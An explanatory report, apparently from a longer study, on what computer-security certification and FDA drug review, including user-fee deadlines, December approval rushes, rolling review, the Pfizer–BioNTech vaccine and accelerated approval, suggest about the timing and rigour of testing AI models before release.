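Certification lag made the schemes less useful because government buyers had to choose between an evaluated version and a newer one that might have better features and fixes for known faults. But lag was probably not the main reason the Orange Book failed, since faster evaluations seem unlikely to have saved its higher classes.

Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and even the military found them awkward. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a system based on them for military messages and found it almost unusable. Even with instant certification, strict rules would have got in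 the way of ordinary work, and every exception would have weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure.

Lipner blames the fate of the high-security products on this weak demand and on requirements that had little value for most customers. The record of the lower classes supports his point about demand. In 1987 a government policy, "C2 by '92," required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The NCSC completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, including 17 in 1994. More vendors had their products evaluated once their customers had to buy evaluated ones, so slow evaluators were not the only reason for the small number in the 1980s. These totals don't show that individual evaluations became faster, though, so certificates could still have arrived late.

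Delay and weak demand are also hard to separate completely. A customer has less reason to ask for a certified product that will be two versions behind, and a vendor has less reason to pay for an evaluation that will finish when the product is nearly obsolete. Lipner does not measure this effect, but it probably mattered more for C2, where the features were useful and customers mainly wanted them in a current product, than for A1, where hardly anyone wanted the product.

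The evaluations may not have made computers safer. In the late 1990s independent researchers began finding and publicising flaws in commercial products, and according to Lipner it became evident that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. Lipner cites a talk at the 2008 Common Criteria conference but gives no figures, so evaluation may have had a small benefit that nobody measured.

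The people who ran and used the American scheme gave GAO a more favorable account. NIAP officials said evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and an average evaluation led to two or three fixes. All four vendors that GAO asked about this said the process had found faults in their products or documents. Fifteen of the 18 agencies reported some benefit, most often that the list of evaluated products helped them decide what to buy.

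Both accounts can be true. Suppose a product contains 200 exploitable flaws and an evaluation removes three. The product is better, but an attacker needs only one of the remaining 197. Some of the fixes probably concerned documents or minor functions. A vendor could also exclude a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. The certificate would then be accurate, but the customer would still receive the fault.

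NIAP could not settle the matter because it had no measure of its own effectiveness, even though the government had by then been evaluating commercial computers for more than twenty years. The laboratories had records of what they found and what vendors fixed, but confidentiality agreements with vendors had kept NIAP from collecting them. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, and the Defense Department agreed and said it had begun to gather them. Counts of fixes would have helped, but they would not have shown whether evaluated products suffered fewer successful attacks.

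### What the history suggests for AI

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the cybersecurity expert Stewart Baker calls security standards and testing "at best a partial success", though still the closest thing to an answer anyone has found. He thinks we may learn a lot from their failures about how AI standards will succeed and fail.

Baker argues that a testing scheme keeps the "DNA" of the time when it was designed. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which summarises case studies from eight fields, reports that experts in all of them considered early design choices important because they are hard to scale back or undo later. The Orange Book, for example, was designed for classified data on large shared computers, and the NCSC was still rating machines without their network software in 1991. An AI testing law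 that listed today's main concerns, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, could similarly keep evaluators busy with old dangers while new ones appeared. A law that left the list open would let them adapt, but developers might then face the shifting requirements that frustrated computer vendors.

Microsoft also contrasts fields such as aviation and medicine, where strict testing before release gives strong assurance but adapts slowly, with cybersecurity, where testing may serve more to reveal risks than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft develops AI and has an interest in which approach governments choose. It also leaves out why cybersecurity testing became lighter. American officials tried for decades to require certificates for products sold to parts of the government, and they turned to lighter methods after the heavier ones disappointed them. That experience counts against copying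 the Orange Book, but it is weaker evidence against strict testing in general, because the requirements were poorly chosen.

OpenAI has recently averaged one release every 56 days, so an evaluation lasting 20 to 28 months would span 11 to 15 of its releases. AI testers have so far avoided such delays by working for days or weeks, mostly with tests they prepared in advance. Their evaluations are therefore closer to the later, narrower ones under the Common Criteria than to those under the Orange Book, and they run the same risk of missing whatever the tests do not cover.

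Even a late evaluation could improve a vendor's later products, because the vendor could change its development methods in response to weaknesses the evaluators found. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products, and laboratory officials said that vendors often adopted the evaluators' test methods for their own quality checks. A late report on an AI model could help its successor in the same way, provided that the developer trains the two similarly and that the first model has not already done serious harm.

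## Did faster drug review let more harmful drugs through?

The United States roughly halved its review time for new drugs during the 1990s, and researchers still disagree about whether this made patients less safe. Faster review probably caused some additional harm. The best evidence concerns drugs approved in a rush, just before a deadline or at the end of the year, although officials at the drug regulator dispute part of it. Americans also began to get new drugs sooner relative to people in other countries, so more Americans were among the first to experience the side effects. It is much less clear whether a shorter review is dangerous in itself.

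Researchers can study these questions better for drugs than for computers, because drug regulators record when they approved each drug and collect reports of what happened to patients. The American computer-security scheme never measured whether its certificates prevented attacks.

### Thalidomide and the drug lag

In the late 1950s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved most new drugs within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette. A company could normally start selling a drug if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere also gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. The drug never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept telling the American manufacturer that its evidence was inadequate. By late 1961 doctors in Germany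 and Australia had linked the drug to the defects.

Kelsey's doubts were well founded, and she had noticed reports of nerve damage, but she did not discover the birth defects by reading the application. Her delay protected Americans largely because the birth defects came to light in other countries, where people were already taking the drug.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to show in controlled trials that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Reviews slowed. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that British patients were getting many new drugs well before Americans, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making the remaining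 ones noticeably better.

By the late 1980s, a typical drug took more than 12 years to get from the laboratory to approval, including 2.6 years of FDA review, according to Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*. They also describe a common explanation for the agency's caution. A reviewer can wrongly release a harmful drug or needlessly delay a good one. When the FDA has to recall a harmful drug, everyone can see the error, and the agency's reputation suffers. Patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner are much harder to identify.

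In the 1980s, AIDS activists drew attention to those patients. The FDA created fast routes for drugs that treat life-threatening diseases, and Congress then set out to speed up the review of all new drugs.

### Fees in return for deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays the FDA when it applies for approval of a new drug. The fee was $573,500 in fiscal year 2004, and the FDA had to spend the money on reviewing new drugs. In return, the agency agreed to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months, later shortened to ten, for the rest.

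The FDA can meet a deadline without approving the drug. It has to give a complete answer, which may be a refusal or a list of problems for the company to fix. But if it missed too many deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. Its dependence on company fees grew, and by fiscal year 2014 companies were contributing $760 million, more than 60% of what the FDA's drug center spent on reviews, according to Wolfe (2014), a physician writing in *The BMJ*.

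Reviews became much faster. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, reports that reviews averaged 31 months for drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 and under 17 months for those approved from 1996 to 2001. Another study, which Grabowski and Wang cite, found a fall from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002. It attributed only about two thirds of this fall to the Act, because reviews were already getting shorter before the Act.

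Grabowski and Wang's own figures show a larger fall in review times, but they exaggerate it. In their sample, the average fell from 29 months to 10 for priority drugs and from 43 months to 19 for standard ones. The sample starts with drugs approved in 1992, so it includes older applications only if the FDA was still undecided about them by then, and leaves out the quick reviews of earlier years.

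### Approved just before the deadline

The deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimates, for each month of review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had dropped about twelvefold. There was no such peak before the Act.

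For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month after Congress shortened the deadline. The drop after the tenth month was not statistically significant, but it is hard to explain why the peak moved unless the deadline caused it.

A burst of approvals before a deadline does no harm if the reviewers have finished their work. Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in a 2008 study in *The New England Journal of Medicine* by comparing drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that the deadline drugs were two to three times as likely to leave the market later for safety reasons. They were also two to seven times as likely to get a new black-box warning, the FDA's most prominent label warning. Three FDA officials,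 Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal with evidence that the result was not robust.

Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using a longer sample of 337 drugs. They controlled for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year of application. The deadline drugs again did worse. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the standard errors in their paper.

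| Later event | Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| End of sales of some form of the drug | 1.54 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 10% of other drugs later got a black-box warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean that about 27% of deadline drugs got one.

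The interval for withdrawals is very wide because withdrawals are rare. In Grabowski and Wang's sample, which covers much of the same period, only 12 of 293 drugs left the market. With so few cases, a wrong date for two or three drugs could change the result. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, therefore raises a serious objection. They found several clear errors in the 2012 data and argued that the analysis had left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Two of them had written the FDA's earlier reply, so they were hardly neutral, but other researchers could check their factual claim.

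The drugs approved just before the deadline may also have been harder cases. A reviewer with no doubts can approve a drug early, while a worried one will probably use all the time available. Whatever worried the reviewer may later cause safety problems that an extra month of review might not have prevented. Carpenter and colleagues matched similar drugs to reduce this bias, but they could match only on recorded characteristics.

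A study by other researchers supports the deadline finding. Downing and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an official safety communication. Drugs approved near their deadline had these events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if quick reviews were generally dangerous.

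If deadlines do cause harm, it may come from the last stage of the review, when officials settle the wording of the label. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines made them rush this work and left too little time to consult outside experts. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. They found weaker evidence that, among these drugs, those approved at the last moment were the least likely to go before one. A committee can make a real difference to the label. In a sample of 26 meetings from 2008, committees discussed the label at every one, and only two of the discussions were superficial.

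A later black-box warning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA should have rejected the drug. The FDA may have been right to approve it but wrong about the dose or about which patients should avoid it.

### Rushing at the end of the year

The best work since 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), examines a December rush in drug approvals, which no law requires. It covers 3,312 American approvals since 1980 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if regulators had spread approvals evenly over the year.

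Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before the Lunar New Year in Asia. Official deadlines do not explain this pattern, since they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. Annual targets do not explain it either, because the FDA counts its approvals by a fiscal year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators want to finish pending work before a new period begins.

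In both the United States and Europe, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in other months. The European estimate is more reliable, because the American one is only borderline significant. Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month also had more reported adverse effects. In years when the FDA made an unusually large share of its approvals in December, that month's drugs had more problems per drug.

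Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and in the United States neither market size nor priority status explained the difference. Drugs due for a decision in December were also no more dangerous than others, and the extra problems appeared only in those actually approved then. This suggests that the cause was not companies timing their weakest applications to reach reviewers at their busiest.

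This finding makes it more likely that deadlines are harmful too, because it shows a similar effect where the date of the application had no role. It does not settle the dispute over the user-fee Act, because reviewers may have rushed every December since long before 1992. If so, the Act did not cause that part of the harm.

Cohen and colleagues also estimate the cost of the December rush in lives. They start with 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the European Union, and about 1,200 reported adverse effects for a comparable drug. An increase of 20% gives

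77 × 1,200 × 0.20 ≈ 18,500

extra reports a year. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which implies some 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions raise the figure to as many as 9,000. These numbers are very rough. A report records a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and many deaths go unreported. Even so, the calculation shows how a modest effect on each drug can become large when millions of people take them.

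### Does a shorter review miss more?

The most direct evidence that speed itself is dangerous comes from *The risk we bear* (2008), by Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University. She studied 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and counted the serious reactions reported in each drug's first two years on the market. According to AHRQ, the total was 96,751, including 17,797 deaths. Drugs whose reviews were ten months shorter had 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. For an average drug in the sample, this means about 37 more serious reactions, six of them fatal.

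Priority drugs get quicker reviews and often treat very sick people, so a simple comparison of drugs reviewed quickly and slowly would make speed look dangerous even if it were harmless. Olson adjusted for this, as well as for the number of people taking each drug, the patients' conditions and ages, and how long the drug had been on sale abroad.

Grabowski and Wang reached a different conclusion from a similar analysis of 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002. They found no significant relationship between review time and serious reactions or hospitalisations. Priority drugs had about 57 more serious reactions a year than standard ones (the average for the whole sample was 60), but review speed did not seem to be the reason.

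The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Like Olson's, Grabowski and Wang's main estimate showed more reactions after shorter reviews, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. In one version of their calculation, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug each year. That is a 10% increase over the average of 12, almost the same as Olson's. Grabowski and Wang discount this result because a few unusual drugs may have produced it, and it disappeared when they looked only at drugs submitted after the Act.

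Both studies also depend on voluntary reports, which can increase for reasons unrelated to safety. *How safe are new drugs?* notes that reported reactions in Canada rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Doctors may watch a new drug more closely, or get better at reporting reactions.

There is also a limit to what reviewers could find with more time. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for signs in the FDA's review data that could have predicted these later problems. Priority status and an initial boxed warning were useful signs, but most other easily quantified information was not. The researchers concluded that the later problems might not have been avoidable with the data reviewers had. The officials who did the study also pointed out that doctors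 accept more risk in drugs for serious conditions, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Trials are too small to reveal some side effects, and spending more months reviewing the results would not change that. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%.

A company has usually finished its main trials by the time the FDA's clock starts. The user-fee Act did not shorten those trials, and their average length grew. Faster drug review therefore cuts the time for reading and discussing evidence, while an AI tester who loses a week also loses a week of experiments. Even a firm finding that ten-month drug reviews are safe would be weak evidence of how short an access window can safely be.

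### Getting the drug first

Until the mid-1990s, most new drugs reached Europe and other countries before the United States. The FDA could see what happened to patients abroad and then refuse a drug or approve it with better warnings. Faster reviews took away much of this information, though international harmonisation of drug rules also contributed.

Grabowski and Wang found that a drug that reached the United States a year after its first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer serious reactions a year than one launched first in the United States. That difference is a third of the average, and it held up in almost every version of their analysis. The length of the delay mattered. An earlier launch abroad did not by itself predict fewer reactions, presumably because a few weeks of sales reveal little.

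This had happened with thalidomide. The drug lag denied Americans useful drugs, but it also meant that new drugs were first tested on large numbers of people elsewhere. When the United States stopped waiting, its patients took on part of that risk. The total harm worldwide need not have risen, because somebody always has to take a new drug first.

Olson found more adverse reactions after faster reviews, even when accounting for earlier launch. Earlier launch also does not explain why drugs approved in December did worse than drugs approved in other months.

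### Drugs approved before and after 1992

A simpler approach is to compare the safety of drugs approved before and after the Act. Frank and colleagues (2014), whose study Wolfe discussed in *The BMJ*, examined 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009. Within 16 years of approval, about 27% of the drugs approved after the Act had received a new black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21% of those approved before it. But *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. Earlier research that Grabowski and Wang cite found no change in the share of drugs withdrawn.

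None of this is strong evidence about review speed, because much else changed at the same time. The FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings, and companies developed more drugs for serious diseases. Carpenter and Cohen avoided most of these problems by comparing drugs approved under the same rules but at different points in the review period.

Even if harm did increase, the Act may have done more good than harm. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) sets out a method for comparing the two. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost. This upper limit assumes that the Act caused every safety withdrawal among drugs submitted under it and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

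Those assumptions make the estimate of harm from withdrawn drugs far too high, but the calculation leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. This omission is large because regulators usually respond to a problem by changing a drug's label, not withdrawing it. Of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020, 33 later got new warnings and only two left the market for safety reasons, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The estimate of lives saved is also uncertain. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary from NBER, the economists' research organisation that issued the working paper, notes that the method relies only on approval dates, withdrawal dates and sales. Sales are an imperfect measure of benefit, because patients buy some drugs that turn out not to help them much. The Act probably prevented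 more loss of life than it caused, but a ratio of three or five to one is more precise than the evidence allows.

### More reviewers or a stricter clock

The Act sped up FDA reviews by paying for more reviewers and setting deadlines. These should have opposite effects on safety, because more people can do the same work in less time, while a deadline on its own may force them to do less of it. Staff at the FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though not all of them reviewed new drugs and fees did not pay for all of the growth.

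Little's law helps to separate the two. Suppose S reviewers divide their time equally among the L drugs under review, and each review lasts W years. Each drug then gets (S/L) × W reviewer-years of work. Since L = λW, where λ is the number of applications that arrive each year, this simplifies to

S/λ

and the length of the review drops out. With 100 reviewers and 50 applications a year, each drug gets two reviewer-years of attention, whether its review takes 30 months or 15. In the slower system, each reviewer just has twice as many files open at once.

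This may explain why the evidence against short reviews is weaker than the evidence against rushed ones. The average review time can fall because drugs spend less time waiting, which doesn't reduce the attention each one gets. A rush before a deadline or a holiday can reduce it, because the same reviewers have to make many decisions in a few weeks. The formula also assumes that reviewers can work equally well at any time. In practice, they have to wait for a committee to meet or a company to answer a question, and some doubts take time to form.

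Neither of the main studies found that the extra reviewers made drugs safer at a given review speed. Once Olson had allowed for review time, going through the user-fee system made little difference to a drug's safety, and Grabowski and Wang found the same. Harm from deadlines could have cancelled out a benefit from the extra staff, and these comparisons could not separate the two effects.

Review performance depends on more than money and deadlines. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* compared 12 of the FDA's review divisions between 2004 and 2012 and found wide variation in their performance, although all of them worked under the same Act. The FDA also had trouble moving staff to where the work was, according to the 2003 inspection. A bigger budget does not help much if the specialist needed for a review has four drugs due in the same month.

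Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for bunching that would not lengthen the average review or delay drugs approved in quieter months such as March. Regulators could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months, or they could re-check drugs approved in the December rush in January, before they go on sale.

FDA reviewers have another advantage over AI testers. They can keep working on an application past its deadline, and the drug stays off the market until they approve it. Apollo had no such power over the release of GPT-6 Astra.

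## How do fast-track and rolling drug reviews save time?

Drug regulators save time by moving a drug up the queue, by starting their review before the company has finished its work, or by approving a drug on early evidence and demanding the rest later. The first two need not weaken the evidence, but they take up staff time. The third lets patients take a drug before anyone knows whether it helps them, and companies have often been slow to find out. The Covid-19 vaccines show how much waiting regulators can remove when governments pay for it. Since 2025, the United States has tried to review selected drugs in one or two months, which has produced some quick approvals but has also caused alarm among reviewers.

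### What each program shortens

The FDA has four main programs for drugs that treat serious conditions, and a drug can be in several of them at once. The table is based on the FDA's *Expedited Programs for Serious Conditions* (2014), which predates a 2022 law on accelerated approval.

| Program | What it shortens | What a drug needs to qualify | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review | The FDA's target for a decision, from ten months to six | A likely significant improvement in safety or effectiveness | Other drugs may wait longer |
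| Fast track | The gap between finishing part of an application and the FDA reading it | Potential to meet an unmet need, which laboratory data can show | Staff may spend time on a drug that fails |
| Breakthrough designation | Development, through better-planned trials | Early results in patients that suggest a substantial improvement | Senior staff time |
| Accelerated approval | The trials a company must finish before it can sell the drug | An effect on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit | Patients may take a drug that doesn't help |

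Priority review shortens the FDA's target for deciding on a new drug from about twelve months after it receives the application to about eight, without changing the evidence required. Both figures include a 60-day check that the application is complete. Unless the agency adds staff, reviewing one drug sooner delays others. If one team handles ten applications in turn, each taking a month, moving the last to the front means it is decided nine months sooner and each of the other nine a month later. The total wait is the same, and giving all ten priority would save no time, so priority is worthwhile only if the favored drug matters more than those it overtakes.

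A company can get fast track status early in development, sometimes on animal results alone. The status gives the company more meetings with reviewers and may let it submit the application in parts. Breakthrough designation requires stronger evidence, including results from patients. In return, the FDA involves senior managers and advises on the design of trials from as early as the first ones in humans. For a rare disease that doctors understand well, for example, the FDA may accept a trial without a control group. The trials can then be smaller or shorter, but the FDA warns that a company that leaves out something necessary may delay or lose its approval.

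The computer evaluators behind the Orange Book tried not to give vendors this kind of advice, and some vendors learned late that they had misread a requirement. Early advice prevents that, but a reviewer who helped plan a trial may be slower to find fault with it. The FDA's main protection is that it still reviews the full data before approving a breakthrough drug. It can also cancel the designation if later results disappoint, which frees its staff to work on more promising drugs.

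Accelerated approval saves time differently from the other programs. It lets the company apply sooner, with less direct evidence, but CenterWatch's *FDA expedites drug/biologic development and approval* points out that it does not shorten the review itself.

### Reading an application in parts

In a rolling review, a company submits each section of its application as that section is finished. Sections cover topics such as manufacturing, toxicology (mostly tests in animals) and clinical trials. The FDA generally wants complete sections, not drafts. It can accept a section without promising to read it right away, because the timing depends on its staffing and workload.

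How much time this saves depends on who does the reading. Suppose a company has its manufacturing section ready now, its toxicology section in two months and its clinical section in six, and that the sections take three, two and four months to review. A single team that waits for the complete application and then reads the sections in turn finishes after

6 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 15 months.

If the team reads each section as it arrives, it finishes the first two by month 5 and the clinical section by month 10. But the FDA's chemists, toxicologists and physicians can work at the same time. They could start on the complete application in month 6 and still finish in month 10, so reading early would save no time.

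A rolling review would save time if the reviewers found a problem. Say the chemists discover a manufacturing fault that takes the company five months to fix. In a rolling review, they find it by month 3 and the company fixes it by month 8, while the physicians are still reading. Without a rolling review, they find it in month 9 and approval has to wait until month 14.

If the clinical trial fails, all the work the agency's staff did on manufacturing and toxicology is wasted, according to BioCentury. In the example, that would be five months of specialists' time. Regulators can take this risk for a few promising drugs but probably not for every application.

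Rolling review also makes reviews look shorter in official figures than they are. The FDA starts counting only when the application is complete, and by then reviewers may have been working on it for months.

### The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine

The American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed the first Covid-19 vaccine that the United States and the European Union authorised. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) used a rolling review for it. The FDA first gave it an emergency use authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval.

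| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2020 | The companies begin the final stage of their trial |
| 6 October 2020 | The EMA starts its rolling review, beginning with laboratory data |
| 18 November 2020 | The companies announce the final analysis of effectiveness |
| 20 November 2020 | They ask the FDA for emergency authorisation |
| 1 December 2020 | The EMA receives the formal application |
| 10 December 2020 | The FDA's outside advisers vote 17 to 4 in favor |
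| 11 December 2020 | The FDA authorises emergency use |
| 21 December 2020 | The EMA recommends the vaccine and the European Commission grants a conditional authorisation |
| 23 August 2021 | The FDA grants full approval |
| October 2022 | The Commission converts its conditional authorisation into a standard one |

The EMA normally allows up to 210 days for assessing a medicine, not counting the time a company spends answering questions. It recommended this vaccine 20 days after the formal application, but it had already been reading data for eight weeks, so the fairer figure is 76 days from the start of the rolling review. The FDA took 21 days to authorize emergency use. For full approval, the companies submitted their application in parts and completed it on 18 May 2021, and the FDA approved it 97 days later.

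Much of the speed came from what the companies did before the review. They combined the early and late stages of testing into one continuous trial, so they could move to tens of thousands of volunteers soon after the first safety results. They expanded their factories while the trial was still running. The EMA read the laboratory and manufacturing data during the same months. In an ordinary program, a company is more likely to wait for each result before paying for the next step, because most drugs fail and the money would be lost.

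Governments took on part of that risk. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. Germany granted BioNTech up to €375 million. Regulators also concentrated their staff on the pandemic. The EMA formed a task force of experts from across Europe, and FDA reviewers worked through the Thanksgiving holiday. Neither agency could have done this for dozens of other medicines at the same time.

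The trial itself was not small. About 43,000 people took part, half of whom received the vaccine. By the final analysis 162 people in the placebo group had caught Covid-19, and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the estimated effectiveness was

1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%.

A trial like this ends when enough people have fallen ill, and the autumn wave of infections made that happen sooner. Reviewers also had an endpoint (the outcome a trial measures) that few people disputed, which was whether a volunteer had both symptoms and a positive test.

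The regulators did give up some follow-up time. In October 2020 the FDA asked vaccine makers to follow at least half their volunteers for two months after the last dose. Two months was long enough to catch most common side effects, but not to show how long protection would last. Evidence on pregnant women was also lacking. The EMA required further manufacturing data and gave the companies until December 2023 to submit the final report of the trial, which was to follow volunteers for two years.

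Surveillance soon filled some of the gaps. In the first ten days of American use, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found about 11 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million first doses. The companies' follow-up showed that effectiveness fell from 96% in the first two months after vaccination to 84% after four to six months. The most important new risk was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Oster and colleagues (2022) counted about 106 reported cases per million second doses among American boys aged 16 and 17, the group with the highest rate for this vaccine. Regulators added warnings and continued to recommend the vaccine. When the FDA granted full approval, it required the companies to study the long-term outcomes of myocarditis.

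A slower review would not have found the myocarditis. At 106 cases per million, a trial needs about 28,000 vaccinated boys of that age for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and the trial had fewer than 22,000 vaccinated people of all ages. More months of follow-up would have revealed the declining protection, but would have meant withholding the vaccine during a winter when thousands of people were dying every day. The vaccine was a good candidate for a fast review because the evidence of benefit was strong and delay would have been extremely harmful, neither of which is true of most drugs.

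### Approval on indirect evidence

The FDA can grant accelerated approval when a drug affects a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that doctors expect to predict a benefit but that is not itself a benefit. For example, a scan may show within months that a cancer drug shrinks tumors, while it can take years to learn whether patients live longer. The FDA also gives the example of a fall in the amount of HIV in the blood. It can accept an early clinical result too. It approved one multiple sclerosis drug because patients had far fewer relapses over about 13 months, and required the company to continue the trials to check whether the effect lasted two years.

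A surrogate can mislead even when it tracks the disease closely. In the FDA's example, an antibiotic that lowers a patient's fever may be curing the infection, but an anti-inflammatory drug can lower the fever just as well without affecting the infection. Doctors have made similar mistakes with some drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats and others that raised "good" cholesterol, but did not give patients the expected protection from heart disease.

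The company usually has to run a confirmatory trial after accelerated approval. Until the trial finishes, patients may be taking a drug with side effects and no benefit. The FDA also points out that the trials before approval are generally fewer, smaller or shorter, so it knows less about rare and delayed harms.

Most of the record on accelerated approval comes from cancer drugs. Beaver and colleagues at the FDA reported in *JAMA Oncology* (2018) that companies had confirmed a benefit for 51 of the 93 accelerated approvals for cancer treatments between 1992 and 2017, after a median of 3.4 years. Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2019) found in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19 of the same 93. The second count is lower because the FDA often accepts slower tumor growth as a benefit and sometimes accepts tumor shrinkage again, the same kind of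 evidence it used for the first approval.

A later study in *JAMA* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) allowed more time for the trials to finish, following 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. By then, trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for 20 of the approvals (43%). The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, so at least nine of those conversions lacked such evidence.

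This is a poor record if one expects approved drugs to work, but it doesn't prove that the other drugs were useless. Patients in the control group of a cancer trial may switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which can hide an effect on survival. A patient with no other treatment may reasonably take a drug that has about an even chance of helping. The case for doing so gets weaker the longer the uncertainty lasts, and some companies have been slow to finish the trials that could resolve it. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of these, a trial had passed its original completion date.

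A drug can stay on the market for years after a trial finds no benefit. The FDA approved Makena, a treatment to prevent premature birth, in 2011 because it appeared to prolong pregnancy. The company still had to show that babies were healthier as a result. In 2019 it reported that the drug had neither improved babies' health nor reduced premature births. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

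### Aduhelm and the 2022 law

Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, made these weaknesses famous. Biogen stopped its two main trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that both would fail. When it analyzed more complete data, one trial showed a slight slowing of patients' decline at the high dose and the other showed none. In November 2020, the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

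The FDA gave Aduhelm accelerated approval anyway in June 2021 because the drug removed amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many researchers believe contribute to the disease. Three advisers resigned. Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year. About 41% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling or small bleeds on their scans, compared with about 10% on placebo.

Biogen had until 2030 to confirm that the drug helped. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for it only in clinical trials, and sales stayed very low. Biogen dropped the drug in early 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so patients and doctors will probably never learn whether it worked.

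Removing amyloid may still help patients. A later drug of the same type, Leqembi, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval six months later, after a trial found that it slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. The effect on a patient's daily life is modest, and experts still disagree about whether it justifies the risks. But the confirmatory trial had finished before the accelerated approval, so patients did not have to wait until 2030 to learn whether the drug worked.

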